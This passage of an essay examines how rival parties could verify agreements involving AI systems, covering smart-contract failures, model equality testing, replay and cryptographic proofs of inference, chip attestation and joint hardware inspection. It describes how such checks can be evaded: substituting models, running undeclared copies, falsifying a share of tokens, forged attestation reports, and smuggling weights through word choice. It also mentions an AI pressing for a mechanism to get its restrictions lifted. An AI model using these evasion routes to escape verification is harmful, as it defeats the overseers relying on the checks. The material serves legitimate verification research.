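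Handing resources to a jointly built machine works well for money but less well for anything that loses value in the transfer. If A is an unreadable network, the machine needs a copy of A to act exactly as A would have, so the parties would again depend on a network they can't read. The machine could use a simpler fallback, such as returning whatever A put in, but it couldn't return an army that had already disbanded. It must also be able to verify that B has transferred everything, or it will start cooperating while B keeps a hidden reserve.

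One commenter suggested transferring resources gradually and in plain view. Another replied that this would not remove the difficulty, because if the parties can transfer a small fraction without risk, they can transfer everything at once the same way, and if they can't, each step still exposes them to some treachery. Walter makes a very similar argument against disarming in small alternating steps.

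### Trust in the mechanism and trust in its setting

A 2026 essay on verifying precommitments divides the trust that remains into trust in the mechanism and trust in the setting. In its example, a child promises not to play a video game during exam week and lets a parent lock the game in a safe with a timer. The parent can inspect the safe, which is the mechanism, to make sure the lock works. But whether the promise holds also depends on the setting, such as whether a friend down the road owns the same game, which the parent cannot learn by inspecting the safe more closely.

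Two cryptocurrency failures show the difference. Both involved smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain (a ledger kept by many computers) and pay it out by fixed rules. Smart contracts are the largest attempt so far to replace a trusted person with code.

The DAO was an investment fund set up in this way in 2016. Its code paid out a withdrawal before recording it. An attacker wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another, and the fund kept paying because its records still showed the full balance. About $50 million left the fund. Until someone fixed this bug, nobody could have proved that the code stopped members from withdrawing more than their balance.

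The investors got their money back because the people who ran the blockchain agreed to change its history. The code had therefore bound everyone only for as long as those people chose not to override it.

Terra's code had no such bug. Its currency, UST, was supposed to stay at one dollar, and the program always exchanged one UST for a dollar's worth of a second currency, LUNA. If UST fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it and make two cents, and their buying would push the price back up. This worked only while people wanted LUNA. With LUNA at $50, the program created a fiftieth of a LUNA for each UST it took in. With LUNA at one cent, it created 100, which drove the price down further. In 2022 holders lost confidence, and about $45 billion of value disappeared in under a week. The program followed its rule throughout. A proof that it would do so would have been correct but would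 not have protected holders, because demand for LUNA was outside the code.

Verification makes failures like the DAO's less likely, but only in the code that the proof covers. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes reports on a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It still had a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers often exploit. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on, and the proof had assumed that this code was correct. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a related gap in blockchain software, where engineers can prove that a model of the code follows a rule but miss a fault because the actual code differs from the model.

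The specification can also be wrong, as it is for the sluice gates. The program lets the upstream state request a negative amount. A request for −100 makes the program subtract 100 from T, although no water flows back through the gate, and the state can then draw 100 more than its share. The proof is still valid, since T never exceeds 0.6F, but T no longer measures the water that the state has taken. One extra line would fix the program, but somebody would have to notice that it was needed. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing specifications and models. Their company sells help with those choices, but the sluice gate example suggests that they are right.

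### Promises too large or too vague for a program

A program can punish a party only with what the program holds. If each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves a deposit, and the program gives a cheater's deposit to the victim, the deposit works like a guarantor's fine, except that each player puts it up in advance. If a successful betrayal were worth 50 instead of 3, the gain from cheating would be 48, and a program that detected half of all defections would need a deposit of more than 96 to deter them. Few parties could lock up that much, and, like a fine, the deposit would not protect the victim.

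Detection also depends on the setting. The gate program receives information only from its gauges, so whoever controls the gauge controls F. The program cannot detect a pipe that the upstream state lays around the dam. Inspecting the program would reveal both breaches only if the parties had thought to connect the program to the right instruments, and somebody would have to guard those instruments.

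A program can constrain Fearon's rising state in a way that reading its present intentions cannot, because the rule the parties install this year will still govern the gates next year, whatever the state wants by then. But the state's army will also be stronger by then, and the program does not control the army, so the state could seize the dam. A full merger in Dai's sense would prevent this by putting both armies under the joint machine, but probably no state would accept that for the sake of a water treaty.

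In an example from the essay on precommitments, an AI works under restrictions that its developer describes as temporary. The AI asks for a program that lists the conditions for lifting each restriction and announces publicly if the conditions have been met but the restriction is still in place. The AI could read every line of the program in advance, but people would still have to lift the restrictions, and the program could not make them.

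Some terms, such as "a fair share in an emergency", are too vague to write as code. The parties can replace the phrase with a formula, which will sometimes give a result that neither of them wanted, such as cutting off a hospital to fill a reservoir. Or they can have a language model decide what is fair, which again leaves the gates under the control of an unreadable network. They could limit the damage by letting the network choose only within fixed bounds, say between 50 and 70 per cent for the upstream state, and proving that the program enforces those bounds. A narrower range requires less trust in the network but will more often rule out a division that both states would have thought fair.

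## Showing that the inspected system is the one acting

The discussion so far assumes that the program or network a party inspects is the one that acts. In a program game this is true by definition, because the text a player submits determines its move. Outside the game, the upstream state could give its neighbour an honest network to inspect and then run its water policy with a different one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a commercial version called fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and serves its users a biased one.

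A common suggestion is that an AI system could let its counterpart study a copy of it until satisfied. The counterpart would need some way to know that the copy was genuine, which the literature on program games hardly discusses. Very capable systems might invent one, but they might also invent new ways to pass off a fake, and nobody knows which would be easier.

To rely on an inspection, a party needs to check four things:

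1. The inspected model produced a given output.
2. That output is what reached the world.
3. No other copy or undeclared computer is acting differently.
4. The system has not changed since the inspection.

Most of the research is on inference verification, which means checking which model produced an output, because customers of AI companies want to know this too. They mainly worry that a provider will save money by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A treaty partner has more to fear from a single false output at the decisive moment, and a method that works well for customers may offer little protection against that.

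### Matching outputs to a model

The easiest step is to publish a hash of the weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same string. Inspectors hash the copy they examine, and anyone who later receives a file can hash it to check whether it is the same one. The hash reveals practically nothing about the weights. But it doesn't show which network produced an output, so a state can publish the hash of one network and run another.

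The parties must also agree on exactly what the hash covers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a careless scheme could give two very different models the same hash even if the hash function has no flaw. This might happen if the scheme left out the order of the weights to conceal the network's design, or if it read the weights before a later step altered them.

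A party that can only send messages to a system can compare the system's replies with those of the inspected copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use 25 prompts and collect an average of ten replies per prompt from each model. They count how often two replies to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If replies from one model match each other noticeably more than they match replies from the other, the models probably differ. The auditor sets the cut-off for this difference so that an unaltered model fails 5 per cent of the time.

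The test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4 per cent. Some were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save computing, and others added a hidden statistical watermark to their text. The test was much weaker against the mildest quantization. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave different replies from Meta's published weights.

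The 77.4 per cent detection rate is well above the 37 per cent that the earlier low-stakes example required at the same rate of false alarms, but the altered models in the experiment answered every request. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that such tests fail when a provider uses another model for a fifth of its replies or fewer, and a party planning one betrayal needs to do so for only one reply. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar test to AI agents, comparing how often they choose each available tool in a set of standard situations. Tool choices are closer to what a treaty partner cares about, but this test also examines habits rather than a particular act.

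### Replaying the computation

An auditor who has the weights can repeat the computation behind a particular output, but the result often doesn't match exactly, even when everybody is honest. Computers round numbers as they go, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which varies with the type of chip and how busy it is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with no deliberate randomness, and produced 80 different replies. Auditors therefore have to allow for small differences.

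Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this by comparing activations:

1. While the model writes, the provider saves the 128 largest activations in its last layer once every 32 tokens. Rounding affects large values least.
2. The provider compresses each set into a record of 258 bytes and sends the records with the reply.
3. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through its own copy of the model, and checks that the same activations are large and have nearly the same values.

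The auditor can process all the tokens at once, whereas the provider had to generate them in order. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a language model on strangers' computers, used the method to check those computers' work and reports audits up to 100 times as fast as generation. In Ong and colleagues' experiments, the method caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues, however, report that its fixed threshold misses small deviations such as quantization.

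A more basic weakness is that a match shows only that the text could have come from the model. If a minister writes the order "open the upstream gates fully", the state can run that sentence through the inspected network, save the activations and send a matching record, even though the network would never have written the order.

Karvonen and colleagues close most of this gap by fixing the randomness in advance. A language model gives every possible next token a score. In many systems, software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that determines the whole sequence of random numbers. If token i has score ℓᵢ and noise gᵢ, its total is

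zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ,

where T is a setting that controls how much chance matters. An auditor who knows the seed can add the same noise, find the token that should have won, and measure how far the total of the token actually sent falls short. Honest providers' tokens matched the auditor's more than 98 per cent of the time, and where they didn't, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The method could identify a model with 4-bit weights almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

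The minister's order would now almost certainly fail. But someone other than the provider has to choose the seed. Otherwise the provider could try seeds until the network wrote what the provider wanted.

Even under such checks, the provider has a little freedom in what it sends. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied how much information a hijacked server could smuggle out through its choice of words. For one 30-billion-parameter model, they cut that amount to less than 0.5 per cent, which would make stealing a large model's weights take more than 200 days instead of about one. Betraying an agreement can take much less freedom than stealing weights. If the network's totals for "open" and "close" are almost tied, the provider can send whichever it prefers and blame rounding.

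Replay also requires the auditor to have the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which is a lot for one rival to give another.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets one party show another that it did a calculation correctly, without the other party repeating the calculation. Suppose somebody claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives the table C. A checker can choose a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of the billion needed to recompute C, and a wrong C almost never passes.

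Proof systems for neural networks extend this idea to the whole computation. The prover commits to the weights and the intermediate values, then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if any step were wrong. In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover also masks its answers so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

zkLLM, a system from 2024, produces zero-knowledge proofs for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. Ong and colleagues extrapolated that a reply of 2,000 tokens would take weeks, but they assumed a separate proof for every token. A prover can wait until the reply is complete and prove all of it at once, as newer systems do.

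*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves that the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B produced a 4,096-token text. The proof takes 92.5 seconds on a single graphics processor and costs 6.4 cents. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof covers the entire reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, but it does not hide the weights, and about 20,000 such proofs would reveal a private model. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400.7 billion parameters. According to Solberg, its proofs check only one token by default and do not cover random choices.

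Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding would rule out an exact proof. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time. Parties to an agreement can avoid this mismatch by inspecting the whole-number version and using it for the agreed task. Performance may drop only slightly, since whole-number versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests.

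Song's FlashProve-Next works with a model as companies actually run it, ordinary rounding included. It keeps the weights, hidden instructions and hidden reasoning secret. Each proof establishes roughly this statement:

> The provider holds a record of the computation that produced this reply to this request. The computation fits the provider's published commitment to certain weights, number formats, hidden instructions and a sampling rule. The share of the computation with errors too large to come from rounding and the share of tokens that break the sampling rule are both below a published limit.

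The proof checks random pieces of the record. In the version that Song tested most fully, the provider commits to the record before an outsider reveals the random number that selects the pieces, so the provider cannot keep trying until the selection misses its cheating. If half the tokens break the rule, the probability that 51 random checks miss them all is 0.5⁵¹, less than one in a quadrillion.

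Both limits are 50 per cent by default, so a provider could falsify just under half of every reply and still pass. These limits are acceptable for catching a provider that uses a cheaper model, because the substitution would spoil nearly every piece. They are no use for the river treaty, where changing one number in an order is enough to cheat. Lowering the limits to 10 per cent would require 6.6 times as many checks and still let through 19 false tokens in a 200-token reply.

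For a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, making a proof took about 570 seconds, or 103 times as long as writing the reply. The proof was 8 MiB, and an ordinary processor checked it in about 11 seconds. Recording the computation as it happened slowed a somewhat larger model by 1 to 13 per cent. Song suggests proving a random 1 per cent of replies, which would roughly double the provider's total computation.

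Other protocols save more computation by checking only part of the model's work. In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the server commits to all its activations, and the client follows a random path backwards through the network, recalculating one neuron in each layer. The server needs only milliseconds to prepare its side. The check detected every substitute model that behaved very differently from the real one, but it reveals parts of the model and is not guaranteed to catch a skilled forger.

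Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, have the provider prove its work on only a few randomly chosen requests, which reduces its capacity by about 1 per cent. They assume that a dishonest provider cheats on at least a tenth of requests. Even if audits detected only 1 per cent of the false replies they examined, about 3,000 audits would expose such a provider with 95 per cent probability. But if a party cheats once in a million replies, 3,000 error-free audits have only a 0.3 per cent chance of catching it.

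| Method | Cost | What the provider reveals | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | One pass over the file | The file, to anyone who checks it | This file is the one inspected |
| Model equality testing | Under $1 per audit | Ordinary replies | The model's usual replies are similar |
| Replay of activations | One fast run of the model | Weights and full prompt | The reply could have come from the model |
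| Replay with a shared seed | One fast run of the model | Weights, full prompt and seed | The model would have chosen nearly every token |
| Solberg's full proof | 41–50 times the original computation | A little about the weights each time | The whole-number model produced exactly this reply |
| Song's sampled proof | About 103 times, for a small model | Nothing beyond the reply and some size limits | More than half of the computation and tokens are as promised |

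The high cost of full proofs matters most to companies that answer billions of requests. If the river network issues one order a day, proving each one at Solberg's price would cost about $23 a year, so the two states have no reason to prove only a sample.

They are also better placed than ordinary customers to demand proofs. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies and found that customers need a provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. A treaty can make that cooperation a condition, so that a missing proof cancels the deal.

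### From output to action

An upstream state can prove that the inspected network ordered a fair release of water and still ignore the order. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict illustrates the problem with two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. A robot's program may output "cooperate" while its arm presses "defect", and reading the program would not reveal this.

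The agenda calls such mismatches credibility gaps and suggests that physical zero-knowledge proofs might help close them. Such a proof shows that something is true of an object without revealing anything else about it. Physicists have proposed one for confirming that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. A similar test might show that a robot's arm follows its program, but only at the time of the test.

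The parties can avoid the gap if every action has to pass through a device they both trust. The program that controls the sluice gates could reject any order without a valid proof that the inspected network issued it. The upstream state could then run other networks, but none of them could move the gates. A proof that takes minutes to generate is fast enough for a daily water order but too slow for intercepting a missile.

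Under this arrangement, the state could still put the same question to the inspected network in many different wordings and pass on only the answer it liked, with a genuine proof. So the parties also have to fix the wording, number the requests and accept only one answer to each.

The network's information must also be correct, just as the gate program needs correct gauge readings. Song's proofs can show what information the network received from an outside source, but not whether it was true.

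Many actions don't pass through any such device. If a network advises a government to keep its troops in barracks, ministers and soldiers still decide whether to follow the advice. The other side has to watch the barracks, and a proof about the network adds little to what observers can see there.

### Undeclared copies and computers

A complete record of what one network did does not cover the other systems its owner runs. The upstream state could use the inspected network for water orders and another to plan the seizure of the dam. If the downstream state cannot observe that second network, the upstream state can deviate from the agreement undetected, however thoroughly inspectors have examined the declared one.

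Gloria Z divides the monitoring of a data centre into three tasks: checking that the owner's declarations are accurate, that the declared work is allowed, and that no work has been left out. Undeclared work is particularly hard to find because a server can run several isolated simulated computers, called virtual machines, and an auditor who verifies everything that happens in one learns nothing about the others.

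A small omission can be enough. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the owner secretly diverts 1 per cent of this capacity. The hidden work then proceeds at

0.01 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second,

and reaches 10²⁴ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z takes that total from a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which uses it as a strict threshold. Real workloads rarely use a chip's full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the hidden work would take about 290 days. To be sure of preventing it for a year, auditors would have to account for all but 0.3 per cent of the data centre's capacity.

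Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. Generating each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so 1 per cent of a single chip could in principle produce more than 150 tokens a second with a 30-billion-parameter model. Measuring computation can therefore help to limit secret training, but it is a poor way to rule out a secret copy.

Gloria Z describes several other ways to look for hidden work. Meters on the power supply and network cables can help distinguish training from ordinary use. Counters on a chip can record how busy it is, although attackers have used such counters to extract legitimate users' secrets. An auditor can demand a calculation that uses the declared weights, with a deadline the chip can meet only if the weights are already in its memory. If the declared material fills the memory, a second model will not fit on that chip. The auditor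 can also rerun randomly chosen jobs to check whether the owner exaggerated the declared work to disguise hidden work. An owner hiding work would have to keep all these measurements consistent.

These methods work only on computers that the auditors know about, and an owner can easily copy the weights to an undeclared building. A few companies make most of the chips, and tracking their sales could reveal a large secret data centre, but probably not the handful of chips needed to run one copy.

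How much a hidden copy matters depends on the agreement. If water can move only through the gates, and only on the inspected network's orders, a secret network cannot take any water. If the agreement is a promise not to attack, the other side has to worry about every system that could help with an attack, and about people who could attack without such a system.

### Changes after the inspection

Even if an owner runs nothing else, the inspected system may soon change. Developers often fine-tune their models (train them further on new examples), which changes the weights and therefore their hash. If the gates accept only orders with a proof tied to the published hash, they will immediately reject orders from the fine-tuned model.

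Without such proofs, statistical tests can still detect some changes. Gao and colleagues' test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. But the other party could learn that a network has changed without knowing whether the change is harmful, and a ban on all changes would also prevent repairs.

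Instead of inspecting every new version from scratch, a party can check how the developer made it from the old one. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose the following procedure:

1. The developer publishes the hash of the original model, and both parties agree on the training examples and settings.
2. The developer divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. It saves the state of the computation at the edges of each block and sends the other party the hashes.
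3. After the training, the other party chooses some blocks to check.
4. A protected area of a processor reruns those blocks and reports whether the results match, without revealing the weights.

The procedure relies on attestation, so the parties must trust the maker of the processor. It can also miss a small intervention. If the developer tampers with one block in 1,000 and the other party reruns 50 at random, it will find the tampering 5 per cent of the time.

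*zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs of training, which would remove the need for a protected processor. The proving time for a 512-token challenge rose only from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds when the model was made 104 times as large, excluding the time to commit to the weights. Neither method can show that the agreed training was harmless.

A party can also change a system's behaviour without touching its weights, for example by adding the hidden instruction "in a drought, protect our own farms first". Song's commitment covers hidden instructions, and the verifier rejected a test reply produced with an altered one. Other settings are easy to overlook. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited the design of WhatsApp's private AI service, it stressed the danger of settings that affect the system but are missing from the record of what was loaded. The parties should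 also include the system's list of tools in the commitment, because a network that can operate a pump can do more damage than one that can only use a calculator.

Agents that keep notes are a harder case because their behaviour can drift from day to day while their weights, instructions and tools stay the same. Song's system links each stage of a conversation to the previous one, so a provider cannot secretly rewrite the history. But an inspector cannot know in advance what the notes will contain, and would have to judge how the network would behave with any notes it might accumulate. That is as hard as predicting its response to every possible input.

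Over a ten-year treaty, both states would probably want to replace their networks several times. The gate program could accept orders only from networks on an approved list, and each successor could join the list after an inspection. Each state could then block the other's upgrades, out of caution or to extract a concession. Somebody would have to decide which refusals were reasonable, which is one of the guarantor's jobs. The parties could have the inspected network vet its successor, but it would have as much trouble reading a neural network as any other inspector.

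Where no gate program stands between a system and its actions, the parties have to repeat the inspection. Suppose a breach takes ten days. If the parties inspect every 30 days on known dates, a cheat can start just after one inspection and finish before the next. If they inspect at random times, 30 days apart on average, the chance that at least one inspection falls within the ten days is 1 − e^(−10/30), or about 28 per cent. To raise this to 90 per cent, they would need to inspect every 4.3 days on average, and each inspection would have to recognise the altered system.

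Re-inspection cannot undo what a system did between inspections. It also cannot stop Fearon's rising state from openly refusing to admit more inspectors once it is strong enough.

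## Who vouches for the hardware

The downstream state can check a proof of inference on its own computer, whatever machine produced the proof. It can't check the program that controls the sluice gates this way, because that program runs on a controller inside the other state's dam. The downstream state has read the program, but only the controller can supply evidence that it is running that program and no other. Some chips can produce such evidence, but accepting it also means trusting the chip's maker.

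### How a chip reports on its software

Attestation is a signed report from a chip stating which software was loaded on it. Cloud companies offer it to customers who rent machines they will never see. In outline, it works like this:

1. The vendor fuses a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Software on the chip cannot read the key.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each stage of its software before running it. The chip combines each new hash h with its running record m, so that the record becomes hash(m, h). A change to any stage, or to the order of the stages, changes the final record.
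3. The other party sends a fresh random number. The chip returns a report containing this number and the final record, signed with a key that the fused key vouches for. The random number prevents the owner from sending an old report.
4. The other party follows the certificates from the signing key up to the vendor's own root certificate. It then checks that the record matches the one the inspected program should produce.

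Many of these chips also encrypt the program's memory, so the machine's owner cannot read it with ordinary software. This lets two parties run a calculation on data they hide from each other. Large AI models also need graphics processors, some of which have their own attestation keys. The main processor can attach these graphics processors' reports to its own.

A valid report still leaves gaps. People inspect source code, but the record identifies the compiled program, so the parties need a build process that always produces an identical file from the same source. Gloria Z notes that this is not yet normal practice. The record also omits any setting the designers forgot to measure, which is the weakness Trail of Bits stressed in WhatsApp's service.

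Another gap opens after start-up, because a program can be present without ever running, and an intruder who takes over the operating system can replace files. The company Tinfoil narrows this gap with a small program that runs first, enforces a measured list of settings, collects reports from the graphics processors and adds the results to the signed record.

The report also does not cover data that leaves the protected machine. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a user runs a personal assistant on a protected cloud machine and confirms by attestation that nobody has altered the assistant. It still sends the user's prompts to Anthropic's servers, because it relies on a model that runs there.

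These gaps are easier to close for the gate controller than for a server that runs a language model. The controller can run one small program with no adjustable settings and never load anything else.

### The vendor as a witness

The chain of certificates ends with a key, called the root of trust, that the verifier must accept without further proof. For most current AI hardware, this key belongs to one of a few companies, such as AMD, Intel or NVIDIA. Anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new key as genuine, can sign a valid report about software that never ran, even without the chip. The parties to an agreement therefore still rely on a third party, but to vouch for the hardware rather than to enforce the agreement.

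A witness is in some ways much easier to find than a guarantor, because it doesn't need an army or have to punish anyone. One chipmaker can serve thousands of agreements without knowing that they exist, and it would lose customers if they caught it signing false reports. Two companies that want to enforce an ordinary contract may find this arrangement acceptable.

Rival states may find it as hard to agree on a witness as on a guarantor. Walter counts a guarantor's stake in the outcome as an asset because it makes the promise to intervene believable, but a stake makes a witness less believable. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American, and a government could order a company to sign a false report, or steal its signing key and sign one itself. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on vendors from one country.

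A false report is also harder to notice than a guarantor's failure. When the promised African force did not arrive in Chad on schedule, everyone could see that, but a forged report looks like a genuine one. A party that controls the vendor can therefore deviate undetectably, as in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. If the reports are the only evidence, the other party has no reason to cooperate.

Adding vendors helps only if they check the same thing independently. Suppose each vendor has a one in ten chance of being under a rival's control. If three independent vendors must all confirm the same fact, the chance that the rival controls all three is one in a thousand. But if all three answer to one government, the chance could be close to one in ten.

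Current systems often combine vendors in a less helpful way. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, a 2026 system for computing on private text, uses Intel's attestation for the main processor and NVIDIA's for the graphics processor. Each company vouches for a different chip, so a false report from either could deceive the user. With the invented figures above, the risk rises from 10 to 19 per cent.

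Physical access is a further problem. Vendors designed these protections mainly against software attacks, including those run by a dishonest administrator. Under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating may own the building that houses the chips, and an owner with physical access and a state's resources can defeat the protections on current chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that NVIDIA did not intend the version of these protections on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

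In June 2026, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an assessment by Gloria Z as the author's own view. It names hardware auditability as the biggest problem, because outsiders cannot check a chip's design, supply chain and manufacture. Even if an auditor could enter the factory, everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

The assessment treats most known security flaws as fixable and points to open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which some Chromebooks already use. But it finds no settled answer to the problem of vendors' keys. One possibility is to derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its manufacture, so that the vendor never has to create a key. Inspectors would still have to record each chip's identity at a time when both sides trusted the chip, and a chip with a genuine identity could still contain a hidden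 flaw.

### Trials between organisations with secrets

Attestation already works well enough for some organisations that want to keep secrets from each other. When an outside body tests an AI company's model, the company wants to protect the weights and the tester wants to protect the questions, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial of a way to protect both sides' secret material. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Each side first published a fake version of its material in the same format as the original. A researcher could use the fakes to write the test code, which both sides then read and approved. The two sides sent the real material,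 encrypted, to a protected machine in Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. The machine ran the approved code, returned the result only to the researcher and shut down.

The trial took 28 minutes, but the transfer and computation took only 71 seconds of that. Most of the work was getting people to agree on what to run. The old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for real secrets. So the trial tested whether two organisations could follow the procedure, but not whether the procedure would stop a determined thief.

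Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation reports. Trask and colleagues note that anybody could run such a service, but the parties would have to trust whoever did. A party could run its own, but the signatures it checked would still lead back to the chip's vendor.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a test of a proprietary model on unpublished prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testing organisation AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without being able to see its weights, while Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses.

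The protected machines were in Google's own cloud, so the company under test owned the hardware that hid the questions from it. The testers may reasonably have thought that Google would not attack its own machines to read some test questions. A state that suspected its rival of preparing for war could not make the same assumption about that rival. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), which sets out the steps of such a test, lets either party rent the machine, but the guarantees still depend on the graphics processor's root of trust.

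Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks regulators and companies could use this approach at scale now. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on privacy-preserving evaluations to inform voluntary standards. But Harack considers it unwise to assume that current versions would withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break them.

### Inspecting the hardware together

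States could rely less on vendors by checking the hardware themselves. Harack and colleagues describe how two rivals could do this for a data centre. Both sides compare the building, equipment and cabling with agreed plans. They then install cameras and other sensors that would reveal tampering without showing what the chips compute. They also review the code before it runs. Inspectors return at random times, when the other side demands it, and whenever the owner replaces equipment.

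Arms control inspectors have long experience with buildings and equipment, but not with anything as intricate as an advanced chip, which has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. Harack and colleagues know of no way to map such a chip without destroying it, or to prove that two of them are identical.

Inspectors could destroy a sample of chips to examine them, but that only helps if a cheat has to alter many chips. Suppose they take apart 100 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre. If the owner has altered 5 per cent of the chips, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is more than 99 per cent. If the owner needs to alter only one, the chance falls to 1 per cent. Even if the sample includes an altered chip, the inspectors might not recognise it. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip during manufacture in a way that is nearly impossible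 to see with an electron microscope.

The parties could avoid this by not using advanced chips for the jobs that inspection depends on. A device that monitors a cable or a door can use older, simpler chips, which the parties could examine or manufacture together. They would also need a shared workshop where each side can watch the other, because if one side tested a device and then handed it over, the other could alter it afterwards.

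Harack and colleagues estimate that the parties could design, build and install simple monitoring devices in as little as several months. The problem of making an advanced chip under joint supervision is still unsolved, partly because firms such as TSMC and NVIDIA would have to reveal trade secrets. A large language model needs advanced chips, but a controller for sluice gates doesn't, so the two states on the river could build the controller together.

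### A data centre overseen by both sides

Even when neither side can check every chip, they can choose where the most sensitive checking happens. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides help to build, guard and monitor a data centre in a neutral country. Below, the operator is the party that runs the AI system, and the inspector is the party that checks it.

1. As the operator's own data centre works, attested chips or jointly inspected network equipment hash the data, models and code in use. The inspector receives the hashes, which serve as cryptographic commitments to that material.
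2. The operator later sends the original data, encrypted, to the neutral centre, which checks it against the hashes.
3. The inspector supplies its tests. It can keep their contents secret, although both sides have reviewed the code that runs them.
4. The centre runs the tests, gives both sides the results and deletes the data.

Normally nothing enters or leaves the centre unless both sides agree. Each side may also reserve the right to wipe or destroy the machines if it fears someone is about to steal its secrets.

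This removes much of the operator's advantage from owning the building, but both sides must still place some trust in vendors, because the neutral centre uses their protected chips to keep each side's data from the other. A false report or a hidden flaw would help a thief less there, since the thief would also have to get the data past both sides' guards. If the operator's own data centre relies on attested chips to produce the hashes, a forged report could corrupt the evidence before it reaches the neutral centre. Harack and colleagues suggest also using network equipment, so that a cheat would have to defeat two systems with different roots of trust.

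The host country is another third party, but the parties don't ask it to judge compliance or punish anybody. They could also use centres in several countries so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close its centre.

A larger neutral centre could provide some of the punishment that a guarantor would. If both sides also moved some of their ordinary AI computing there, either would risk losing it by leaving the agreement. This works like the deposits that a program can hold, and has the same limits.

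The scheme applies only to rules that software can check. It cannot by itself verify an AI system that uses the internet, since the system could exchange information with computers outside the monitored area. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computation in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Builders could plausibly start on a neutral centre now, but some security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

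### A computer from each side

Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers largely give up on advanced chips that two rival states can both trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, each side brings a computer that only it has to trust:

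1. Simple devices on the network cables of the operator's AI servers hash all the traffic that passes.
2. The hashes travel to the inspector along an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator receives the same signal. The operator recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the devices are sending nothing else.
3. The inspector later chooses some hashes at random, and the operator sends the matching data to an isolated set of machines inside its own facility.
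4. These machines include a trusted computer from each side. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, has the AI computation repeated and tests whether it complied with the rules.
5. If the two computers agree, the result goes to both sides. If they disagree, no result leaves and the parties investigate.

The only parts both sides need to inspect are those that control where signals go, and these contain no computing logic. The simplest fibre splitter, for example, is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

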